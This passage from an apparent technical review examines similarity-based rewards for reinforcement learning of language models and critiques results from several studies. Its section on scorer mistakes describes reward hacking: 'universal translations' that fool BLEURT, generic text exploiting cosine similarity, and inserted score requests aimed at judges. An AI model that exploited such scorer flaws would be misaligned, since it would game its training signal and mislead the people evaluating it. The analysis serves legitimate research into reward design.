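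The other common correction is a threshold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, give no reward to a similarity $s$ at or below a threshold $\tau$ and rescale the rest:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

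With a threshold of 0.6, four answers might score as follows.

| Similarity | Reward | Advantage, raw | Advantage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | +1.58 | +1.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.58 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.82 |

The two weakest answers now receive the same advantage, so the difference between them, which may be only noise, no longer affects training. If all four answers were above the threshold, GRPO would cancel the rescaling completely. The similarity reward would provide no training signal for that prompt if all four were below it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the level their model reached after a short first round of fine-tuning.

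### Explanations for a medical entrance exam

Applicants to Italian medical schools sit a multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logic. Pappone and colleagues wanted a model that explains the answers well. OnePix Academy, a company whose products include such explanations, commissioned the work and supplied 28 textbooks. The researchers continued pretraining an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the textbooks, which contained about 4 million tokens. They then fine-tuned it on exam questions from 2011 to 2024, each with a tutor's step-by-step explanation.

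The last stage was GRPO, with 1,000 steps and six answers per prompt. The reward was the plain sum of four parts:

- the corrected similarity between the model's explanation and the tutor's
- 1 point for choosing the correct option
- 1 point for putting the explanation and the answer inside the required tags
- a reward for writing some reasoning before the explanation

In other runs, Pappone and colleagues replaced the embedding similarity with ROUGE-L or a judge's score, or added ROUGE-L to it. The fixed sum is simple, but they acknowledge that parts with different ranges can influence it unevenly.

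Three language models then compared pairs of anonymous explanations for their logic, clarity, completeness and focus. The judges were gpt-oss 20b, GPT-5-nano and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Pappone and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap $\Delta$ between two ratings implies a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

| Training | Elo | Implied win rate of the embedding reward against it |
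|---|---|---|
| GRPO, embedding similarity | 1554.4 | – |
| GRPO, embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 52% |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Continued pretraining only | 1503.8 | 57% |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 1484.7 | 60% |
| GRPO, judge | 1480.6 | 60% |
| Baseline | 1466.8 | 62% |

GRPO started from the model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so that model is the most informative baseline. The judges would prefer the model trained with the embedding reward over this baseline about 60% of the time, a clear but moderate improvement. The ROUGE-L reward also improved on the baseline, but only to about the level of a model that had received continued pretraining alone.

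Pappone and colleagues conclude that adding ROUGE-L weakens the embedding reward, but the 12-point gap is too small to support that. It corresponds to a win rate of 51.7%, which would take roughly 3,000 independent comparisons to distinguish reliably from an even split. They do not report how many comparisons they made.

The weak result for the judge reward is more surprising, because language models also did the final judging and might have favoured a model trained on a judge's scores. That model was rated slightly below the starting model, and its rating varied more than the others. Pappone and colleagues take this as evidence that judge rewards are less stable. However, they do not name the judge they used as a reward or describe its prompt and scale, so the result may reflect one poor set-up. Gunjal and colleagues did get useful gains from a judge that could see a reference answer.

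The embedding reward may have improved the explanations, but it hardly improved the answers compared with the other rewards. Accuracy on the test's logic, mathematics and physics questions was 0.581 with the embedding reward and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the judge. The baseline's accuracy was 0.465, but all the GRPO runs also gave a point for a correct option, and continued pretraining and fine-tuning had already raised accuracy. No tutor or student rated the explanations, so we don't know whether they teach better.

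Pappone and colleagues describe their scorer as an "encoder-only" model and identify it as Qwen3-0.6B, but Qwen3 models are decoders, the type of model that generates text. A decoder computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, whereas an encoder such as BERT also uses the tokens after it. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) explains that the embedding version of the 0.6B model keeps the decoder's one-directional design. That version adds a special token at the end of the text and uses its vector, which can draw on the whole text because the token comes last.

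Either version can serve as an encoder, so the label alone doesn't affect the results. The choice of version matters more, but the paper doesn't specify it. The embedding version learned to place related texts close together, while the plain one learned only to predict the next token. If the paper used the plain model, the poor similarity scores of unadapted BERT suggest that a purpose-built encoder might have given a better reward.

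### Teaching a model Tibetan

Fine-tuning a model on a language with little training data can damage its other abilities. To test whether an embedding reward avoids this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write headlines for Tibetan news. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable text, then ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt on the remaining data, about 90,000 examples for translation and 15,000 for headlines.

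For the reward, they further trained an encoder that already covered Tibetan to place Chinese sentences close to their Tibetan translations. The similarity score from such an encoder barely changes if an answer switches language halfway through, so they added a script score of 1 for text in a single script and 0 for a mixture. The total reward was the script score plus 1.5 times the similarity after the threshold.

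They compared the resulting model with the model after the first 5,000 examples and with a model fine-tuned on all the data. GPT-5.2 also compared the outputs of the last two without seeing the references, and judged some of the comparisons to be ties. They used CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension test, to measure how much ability the models had kept.

| Task and measure | First 5,000 examples | Embedding reward | Fine-tuning on all data |
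|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation: similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | – | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Translation: CMRC average | – | 46.97 | 41.82 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines: similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | – | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Headlines: CMRC average | – | 45.10 | 44.20 |

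Fine-tuning was clearly better for translation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that it mainly copies the surface of the references, but it also scored higher on embedding similarity, which GRPO was trained to raise, and the judge preferred its translations. For headlines, the judge preferred the outputs trained with the embedding reward by 16 points, a gap unlikely to be chance on 621 test articles. This may be because a sentence has relatively few good translations, so imitating the reference works well, whereas an article can have many good headlines.

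GRPO with the embedding reward preserved more Chinese ability after translation training than fine-tuning did, scoring about five points higher on CMRC. Fine-tuning may have changed the model more, because it used a learning rate 40 times higher and went through the data three times instead of once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. On Chinese passages from CMRC, both models had moved almost equally far from the original on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.04, but fine-tuning increased the average prediction error by 0.64, compared with 0.24 for GRPO. However, they report no CMRC score for a model trained with GRPO on BLEU, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from embeddings.

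One comparison of translation rewards used embedding similarity as the test measure. The embedding reward with the script rule reached 0.716, BLEU with the script rule 0.638, and all three together 0.618. Without the script rule, BLEU and the embedding reward combined reached only 0.231, because the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The comparison favours the embedding reward, since that reward trained the model on the same measure used in the test. Adding the embedding reward to BLEU and the script rule unexpectedly lowered the similarity score, which may mean that results vary considerably from run to run.

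In a final test, each translation model was fine-tuned on 1,000 headlines. The model first trained with the embedding reward then scored slightly higher on similarity, again the measure that GRPO had optimised, with 0.569 against 0.546 for the model first trained by fine-tuning. Their ROUGE-L scores were almost the same.

### Similarity as one reward among several

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used the corrected similarity of Pappone and colleagues to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist manipulation. The model had to combine several people's opinions on a policy question into a consensus statement, even if one contribution contained instructions meant to manipulate it. The reference was a consensus statement for the same question without the manipulation. MPNet, an encoder with 768-number embeddings, compared the two texts, and the average used in the correction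 came from 3,000 other statements. Training ran for 4,500 steps with a variant of GRPO and six answers per prompt.

Gudiño-Rosero multiplied the corrected similarity by 2 rather than 4 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. The right factor seems to depend on the encoder and the texts, so a factor from one project may not work in another.

A second reward checked the format, and a third checked whether the statement took the majority's side. Manipulation changed the statement's position in 41.6% of cases after other defences had lowered the rate, and in 20.2% after reinforcement learning. The majority reward trains almost exactly what this rate measures, and Gudiño-Rosero attributes the gain to the explicit counting of opinions. No run isolates the similarity reward, so its contribution is unknown.

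One role-playing experiment suggests that too much weight on similarity can hurt. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that watches a film clip and speaks as one of the characters. One reward uses BERTScore to compare the model's line with a reference line, and three others cover the format, the description of the scene and the reasoning. Raising the BERTScore weight from 1.0 to 1.2, with the other weights at 1.0, lowered a judge's score for fitting the character from 70.5 to 67.3 and its score for visual accuracy from 74.1 to 71.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model began to match the references superficially. However, these drops are large for such a small change, and the paper's main results come from single training runs.

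Similarity also seems to add little when a program can check the answer. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing programs in the logic language Prolog. One set of rewards covered the result, the syntax and the format. Another added rewards for similarity to a reference program and for using the same names. The first set consistently gave the highest accuracy, up to 89.9%. The similarity reward, however, was meant to encourage programs that a person could follow and check.

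### Computing cost compared with a judge

In 2019, O'Neill and Bollegala used older and smaller sentence encoders to reward image captions. They considered models like BERT too computationally demanding because they typically had more parameters than the entire captioning system. Language models have since grown so much that the scorer is now smaller than the model being trained. Pappone and colleagues used a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters to train a model with 8 billion.

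Embedding rewards have been described as "orders of magnitude faster and cheaper" than a judge, but without measurements. A rough calculation supports this for the scoring step. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A 0.6-billion-parameter encoder needs about 0.6 trillion operations to read a 500-token answer, and it has to read the reference only once. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,500 tokens of instructions, reference and answer and then writes a 200-token verdict needs about 27 trillion operations, or 45 times as many. The judge also writes its verdict one token at a time, so it is slower than the operation count suggests.

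The saving on the whole training run is smaller, because scoring is only part of the work. An 8-billion-parameter policy uses about 8 trillion operations to generate an answer and another 24 trillion to train on it. The total per answer is about 33 trillion with the encoder and 59 trillion with the judge, so using the encoder reduces the total by a little under half. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the total would be about eight times as high as with the encoder.

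An embedding reward also needs a reference for every prompt, and paying a tutor to write an explanation as the reference can cost far more than the computing needed for scoring. A judge can grade without a reference, and so can an encoder trained on quality ratings, though the encoder needs those ratings for training.

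## Whether encoder scores stay reliable when a model is trained on them

Similarity to a reference is a sound reward if four premises hold:

1. The reference is a good answer.
2. Answers closer to the reference tend to be better.
3. Among answers to the same prompt, the closest one is the best.
4. That ranking stays correct after training has changed what the policy writes.

The usual evidence for a similarity metric is its correlation with human ratings over many texts. This correlation shows that answers closer to the reference tend to be better overall. But GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, and the metric can rank those in the wrong order every time.

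| Prompt | Answer | Similarity | Human rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | 8 | −1 |
| 1 | B | 0.92 | 7 | +1 |
| 2 | C | 0.70 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | D | 0.72 | 2 | +1 |

Similarity and rating have a correlation of 0.96, because both answers to the first prompt are better and closer to their reference than the answers to the second prompt. But GRPO reinforces the worse answer to each prompt.

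### PrefBERT and the quality of the references

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared similarity rewards with an encoder that they had trained to predict quality ratings. This encoder, PrefBERT, is a cross-encoder with 150 million parameters. It pools the token vectors of the joined text into a single embedding $h$ and computes the reward

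$$\hat r = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training set had 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a rating $s$ from 1 to 5. Training converts the rating to $(s-1)/4$, so a 4 becomes 0.75, and minimises the average squared difference between this target and $\hat r$. The input leaves out the prompt, so PrefBERT can detect an off-topic answer only by comparing it with the reference.

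Li and colleagues trained the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which already follow instructions well. Training made one pass over about 29,500 prompts, with four answers per prompt. The references were replies on a Reddit forum for simple explanations (ELI5), answers by an early OpenAI model (Alpaca), and web documents for which a language model had later written matching instructions (LongForm). Each run used a single reward. One of the rewards was a 3-billion-parameter reward model that doesn't use the reference.

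GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the 3B models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
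| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO, 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained on PrefBERT as highly as one trained on a reward model 20 times PrefBERT's size. Human raters strongly disagreed with GPT-4 about the reward model's policy. By step 60, that policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and people found its answers wordy. GPT-4 rated them highly even though its instructions listed conciseness as a criterion.

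The evidence from human ratings is weaker for PrefBERT itself. Its average of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. PrefBERT leads the untrained model by 0.15 or nearly 0.3, depending on which figures are correct. With 150 prompts and ratings that typically vary by about one point, each average has a standard error of about 0.08, so PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L could be chance. A Bradley–Terry analysis of the human evaluation gives PrefBERT 17.4% of the wins among seven models, ROUGE-L 17.1%, BERTScore 16.4% and the untrained model 12.6%.

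The damage to the smaller policy is much clearer. GPT-4 gave a 4 or 5 to 49.2% of the 1.5B model's answers to the Reddit questions before training on BERTScore, and to 0.9% afterward.

Poor references could explain this. Fine-tuning imitates the references directly, so the fine-tuned model's ratings roughly indicate how good the references look to GPT-4. For the 1.5B model, BERTScore training and fine-tuning led to similar ratings on every collection: 2.34 and 2.18 on the Reddit questions, 1.86 and 2.15 on LongForm, and 3.05 and 3.33 on Alpaca. The BERTScore reward may have worked as designed and pulled the policy towards references that were worse than its own outputs. Li and colleagues blame casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit replies for the weak fine-tuned models.

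PrefBERT used the same references without causing this harm. It was trained on ratings, so it can give a high score to an answer that differs from the reference. It may even make little use of the reference. A run with the references shuffled between prompts would test this.

Even a good reference limits the reward, because an exact copy of it gets the highest possible cosine similarity or BERTScore. An answer that corrects a mistake in the reference can therefore only lose reward. This matters more as policies improve and more of their answers are better than the references.

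### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Adding a single "not" can turn good advice into bad advice. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of negation with SONAR, a sentence encoder. The embeddings of two sentences, one stating that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants and the other that it "may very well be available", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

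This is one pair, but an earlier test on biomedical sentences had a similar result. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) compared sentence pairs that experts had rated as highly similar with pairs in which one sentence negated the other or used an antonym. The contradictory pairs had a higher average cosine similarity with every model tested, though the sample was too small for a significance test.

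Part of the reason is that the standard definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes. Under that definition, "the drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" are similar because they are about the same thing. An encoder can therefore do well on the standard tests and still be unreliable for scoring medical advice.

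Changing a dose causes the same problem, and BERTScore penalizes the change only slightly. Suppose a 20-word sentence matches the reference except that it says "fifty" where the reference says "five", and the vectors for these words have a similarity of 0.8. If the other 19 words match perfectly, precision and recall are both 19.8/20, or 0.99. A correct paraphrase whose words have an average best match of 0.88 scores 0.88. In a 200-word answer, the wrong dose would lower the score by only 0.001. In practice the neighbouring vectors also shift a little, but this is unlikely to bring the wrong sentence's score below the paraphrase's.

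Encoder scores can also miss a swapped place name. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, point out that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have high embedding similarity because both are large American cities. They prefer word-level F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of each text's words that also appear in the other. Word F1 penalises a swapped city, but it also penalises rewording. If the reference is "Plan a weekend in New York City" and articles are ignored, as in their method, "Plan a weekend in Los Angeles" scores 0.55, while "Give me ideas for two days in New York City" scores 0.50.

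An answer can also be missing just one essential thing. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that simulate an online shop by predicting the page that follows each click. They edited 100 real pages in several ways. One edit removed products the shopper didn't need, and another removed the product the shopper was about to choose. A useful score should be higher for the first kind of page, because the shopper can still continue from it.

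| Score | Irrelevant products missing | Needed product missing |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| Word F1 | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Likelihood of the shopper's next action | 0.763 | 0.100 |

BERTScore and word F1 both score the useless page higher, because losing one product changes less text than losing several. The judge, which had no information about what the shopper would do next, also scores it higher. The score in the last row is based on the probability another language model assigns to the shopper's recorded next action given the edited page, compared with the real page. It ranks the pages correctly because it measures the consequence of the change rather than the amount of text changed.

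Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the simulators on word F1 or on the action-based score. They took the tasks that a shopping agent could solve in the real shop, had the agent choose its actions in the simulated shop, and measured the share of tasks it still solved when it repeated those actions in the real one. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the share was 34.5% (10 of 29 tasks) before GRPO, 31.0% (9 tasks) after training on word F1 and 48.3% (14 tasks) after training on the action-based score, so the drop after training on word F1 was a single task. With GPT-4o as the agent, training on word F1 made almost no difference, while training on the action-based score raised the share from 76% to 84%. Huang and colleagues did not train on BERTScore, so its errors on the edited pages suggest a risk in training on it but don't show what such training would do.

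### Ranking several answers to the same prompt

Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested similarity scores on finished answers. Their method, FLIP, gives a small language model only the answer and has it infer the instruction. The reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the real one. An off-topic answer leads to a different inferred instruction, so it gets a low reward.

The scores were tested on four parts of RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers and guessing is right 25% of the time. Averaged over four small models that inferred the instructions, word F1 picked the best answer in 37.4% of cases, BERTScore in 36.1%, ROUGE-L in 35.2%, BLEU in 34.9% and the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings in only 27.7%.

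The gap between word F1 and BERTScore is small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. The poor result for whole-text embeddings is more striking, but the encoder was RoBERTa-Large, a model similar to BERT, and a version fine-tuned for comparing sentences, like Reimers and Gurevych's, might do better. Instructions are also short, so one wrong word makes up a larger share of the text than in a long explanation.

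The GRPO experiment used word F1 as the reward. Training raised the average score over five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model inferred the instructions. When the same model acted as a judge instead, the average was 63.5. This shows that a simple similarity score can be useful in training, but the experiment didn't compare word F1 with embeddings as rewards.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) directly tested BERTScore in training, as part of research on describing what a language model represents internally. Zhao and colleagues gave a model a short text, took a vector from inside the model, and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from that vector. The reference is the original text, so its quality is not in doubt. The second model wrote eight reconstructions for each vector. Zhao and colleagues chose a preferred and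 a rejected one by their BERTScores, then trained the second model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

To test a reconstruction, a language model answered two questions from it alone, one about the gist of the original and one about a detail. The same model then graded the answers against the original.

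| How pairs were chosen | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist question | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail question | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Choosing pairs by BERTScore improved neither gist nor BERTScore itself. Gist fell by 0.007, which is within the variation between runs, since gains varied by about 0.010 across five repeats with another reward. The experiment therefore shows only that these pairs gave the model nothing useful to learn, not that a higher BERTScore makes reconstructions worse. The other two rows are stronger evidence against BERTScore, because training on either question made the reconstructions much more informative while their BERTScore fell.

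The question-based rewards had an advantage because the same model, Qwen3-32B, computed both the training rewards and the test scores. But its grades correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4.1-mini's, so biases specific to Qwen3-32B are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### When training finds the scorer's mistakes

A scorer that ranks a policy's current answers correctly may still overrate text the policy hasn't written yet. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reports an extreme case. BLEURT is a learned translation metric built much like PrefBERT, in which an encoder takes a reference and a translation together and predicts a rating. Training on BLEURT with minimum risk training, which raises the expected score of the translations a system is likely to produce, led to "universal translations", texts that score well whatever the reference is.

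Such a text would be very harmful under GRPO. If it scored 0.9 against every reference while ordinary answers scored between 0.5 and 0.8, it would have the largest advantage in every group where it appeared. Every prompt would then push the policy towards the same text, so the errors wouldn't cancel out. PrefBERT could have the same weakness, although one pass of training did not lead to anything so extreme.

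Plain cosine similarity has a milder version of this problem. Let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be the embeddings of many references, scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine between two of them. Their average $m$ has a squared length of

$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} v_i \cdot v_j \approx c$$

A text whose embedding points in the direction of $m$ would have an average cosine with the references of

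$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{v_i \cdot m}{\|m\|} = \|m\| \approx \sqrt{c}$$

E5's cosines fall in a narrow band, so $c$ could be 0.8. One generic text could then score about 0.89 on average across all prompts and beat a specific, mostly correct answer that scores 0.87. The policy gains reward as the embeddings of its outputs move towards that of the generic text, even if no readable text matches it exactly. Pappone and colleagues correct for similarity to an average text, which removes this incentive. With their factor of 4, the generic text would earn about −0.42.

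The policy normally can't see the reference, which makes it difficult to copy. FLIP lacks this protection because it compares the inferred instruction with the prompt, and the policy can repeat the prompt in its answer. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested this by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into bad answers. FLIP still ranked answers more accurately than judges did under attacks designed for them, such as an inserted request for the highest score. But these were fixed attacks on finished answers, whereas a policy in training can try thousands of variations.

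PrefBERT may have rewarded formatting. The share of the 3B policy's answers that used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, rose from 29% to 81% during training on PrefBERT. Training on BERTScore or ROUGE-L slightly lowered that share. The human raters often found the formatted answers easier to read, so the change was probably an improvement at first. With longer training, the policy might add headings and lists to answers that don't need them, but training lasted only one pass over the data, which is too short to find out.

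### Why the studies disagree

Similarity rewards helped in several of the experiments covered so far but did harm in Li and colleagues' 1.5B run. The experiments differ in many ways at once.

| Experiment | Reward | References | Answers per prompt | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B base model | BLEU | People and language models | 8 | 34.3 to 44.6, judged by GPT-4.1 mini |
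| Pappone and colleagues, fine-tuned 8B model | Corrected embedding similarity | Tutors | 6 | Preferred about 60% of the time by three language models |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Tibetan headlines, fine-tuned 4B model | Embedding similarity and script | News headlines | 8 | ROUGE-L 0.220 to 0.253 |
| Li and colleagues, 3B instruction-tuned model | BERTScore | Reddit, an early model, web documents | 4 | 3.59 to 3.49 by GPT-4, 3.21 to 3.23 by people |
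| Li and colleagues, 1.5B instruction-tuned model | BERTScore | The same | 4 | 3.21 to 2.47 by GPT-4 |

The choice of metric can't be the main reason. BERTScore also worked for Chang and colleagues, whose 7B model reached 44.2 with it.

Reference quality is the explanation that best fits these results. Fine-tuning on the references raised Chang and colleagues' 7B model from 34.3 to as much as 45.8, and lowered Li and colleagues' 1.5B model from 3.21 to 2.57. The similarity reward moved each model in the same direction as fine-tuning. Two results fit less well. Pappone and colleagues' model was rated slightly lower after fine-tuning on the tutors' explanations, yet the embedding reward improved it. Chang and colleagues also got almost the same result with references from a weak model as with Claude's, though both sets came from modern chat models and probably differed less from each other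 than either does from a Reddit thread. The explanation is untested, because neither group trained one policy on both careless references and good rewrites of them.

The starting model probably matters as well. A base model has to learn how to answer a request, and it can learn that from almost any decent reference. An instruction-tuned model can already do this, so more of what it can still learn from the reference is its wording and its faults. That would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that training helped most on prompts where the model's answers were far from the references. None of these experiments compared a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same references. Li and colleagues varied model size, and BERTScore training lowered the 1.5B model's score by 0.74 points but the 3B model's by only 0.10. Each size was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

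Small groups are a weaker explanation. Using four answers per prompt instead of eight makes the mean and standard deviation noisier, and so the advantages too. But PrefBERT raised both policies' ratings with four answers per prompt, so four are enough when the score is informative. Small groups might still make training on a poor score worse, but this is also untested.

Some of the disagreement over the 3B model is due to the choice of evaluator. GPT-4 rated the model slightly lower after BERTScore training, while people rated it about the same. People did not rate the 1.5B models, but the fall in the share of good answers from 49.2% to 0.9% is too large to be explained by a difference between GPT-4's ratings and people's.

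Li and colleagues suggest another cause, that similarity scores change too little to guide training. During the 3B runs, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Since GRPO cancels the scale of the reward, such small changes matter only if the differences within each group are mostly noise. Comparing the reward's ranking of the responses in each group with a human ranking would show whether that is the case.

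### Safeguards

One way to protect a similarity reward is to pay for each part of the reference only once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, developed this for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, such as heating a mug in a simulated kitchen. If an attempt fails near the end, ordinary GRPO discourages all of its steps, including the useful ones. Xu and colleagues take the longest successful attempt in the group as a reference and use a cross-encoder to measure the similarity $M$ between its steps and those of each failed attempt. A matching step in a failed attempt earns

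$$\frac{\max(0,\, M - \lambda)}{1 - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the similarity at which credit begins. The step earns this only if $M$ is above a threshold and the matching reference step lies further along than any that has already earned credit.

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a step with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.8. An agent that picks up the same mug four times would earn 3.2 without the one-time rule and 0.8 with it. In the household tasks, the success rate was 93.7% with the rule and 90.1% without it. This is weak evidence, because the three runs with the rule had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The difference was larger on tasks that involved placing two objects (90.9% with the rule and 77.8% without it), but the runs without the rule varied by 12.3 points.

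Scoring of written answers could use the same rule, so that each reference token can match only one token in the answer. BLEU already limits how often a repeated phrase can count, but with BERTScore, repeating a good sentence barely changes precision and recall. Under the rule, the second copy would lower precision. The rule would not catch a wrong dose or a missing "not". Xu and colleagues also saw no clear improvement from their method on mathematics and code, and they suspect that the cross-encoder couldn't distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

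Names and numbers need an exact check. Zhao and colleagues extract the set of proper nouns and numbers from the reference, $A$, and from the answer, $\hat A$, and compute

$$\frac{2\,|A \cap \hat A|}{|A| + |\hat A|}$$

If the reference contains "400 mg every 8 hours" and the answer has "4000 mg every 8 hours", the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, instead of 1. In their experiments, training on the gist question alone lowered this score from 0.232 to 0.201. When the check made up 30% of the reward, the score was 0.228 after training, and the gist score was 0.344, compared with 0.363 when training on the gist question alone. Like other exact-match rules, the check can reject a correct value written in different units.

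A developer can retrain the encoder to handle negation better. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned a sentence encoder on negation data, and the new encoder's cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in a test set built for this purpose. The test covered only one kind of error and used finished sentences, so training a policy on the encoder's scores could still expose blind spots.

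An easy precaution is to fine-tune a copy of the policy on the references before using them in a reward. If people prefer the original policy's answers to the copy's, similarity to those references is probably a bad target. Samples are also worth checking during training with human readers as well as a judge model, since GPT-4's ratings alone would not have shown how unpopular the 710-word answers were.

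### An experiment that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would vary the likely causes separately. It could use one set of prompts with two sets of references, the original Reddit replies and versions that experts had corrected and rewritten. It would train a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each run would use one of four rewards: BERTScore, cosine similarity from a purpose-built encoder, PrefBERT, or PrefBERT with shuffled references. That makes 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three repeats of each. Group size and training length would stay the same.

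Before training, researchers would measure how often each score ranks a correct paraphrase above a near-copy with a negated sentence, a changed dose or a swapped city. They would also include good answers that take a different approach from the reference. At regular intervals during training, outside readers would then rank the policy's new answers to each prompt without seeing the rewards. If the reward's agreement with the readers fell, the policy would be producing more text that the scorer misjudges. Training should continue until the readers' ratings stop rising. None of these studies clearly trained that long.

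The human evaluation would need more than the 150 prompts that Li and colleagues used. If individual ratings vary by about one point, detecting a difference of 0.15 between two models 80% of the time takes about 700 ratings of each. If training on BERTScore improved the instruction-tuned policy with the rewritten references and harmed it with the originals, reference quality would be the main cause. If it harmed that policy with both sets but helped the base model, the model that training started from would matter more.

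## Rewards computed from the model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can use it to compute the probability of an answer that somebody else wrote. If the policy reasons before it answers, the reward can be the probability it assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. This approach needs no checker, encoder or judge. It has worked about as well as a trained verifier on questions with short answers, but it is much less reliable when the reference answer is long.

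### Scoring a chain of reasoning

The policy writes its reasoning and then an answer. A program removes that answer, puts the reference in its place and runs the policy once over the whole text. This pass generates no new text, so it is fast. It gives the probability $p_t$ of each reference token, given the question, the reasoning and the reference tokens before it. A reference of $T$ tokens can then be scored in three main ways:

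$$R_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad R_{\text{log}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the policy would write the reference word for word. A single unlikely token lowers this product much more than it lowers the mean. For example, if the token probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the product is 0.0066 and the mean is 0.72.

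If the unusual word had a probability of 0.01 after every piece of reasoning, it would shrink all the products in the group by the same factor, and GRPO would cancel that factor. The word becomes a problem when its probability varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

| Reasoning | First four tokens | Unusual word | Product | Mean | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.9 each | 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.72 | −5.03 |
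| Worse | 0.7 each | 0.05 | 0.0120 | 0.57 | −4.42 |

The product favours the worse reasoning because raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five. The sum of logs always ranks answers in the same order as the product, but it separates very small probabilities more clearly. Raising a probability from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-39}$ adds 2.3 to the sum of logs and almost nothing to the product.

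### VeriFree

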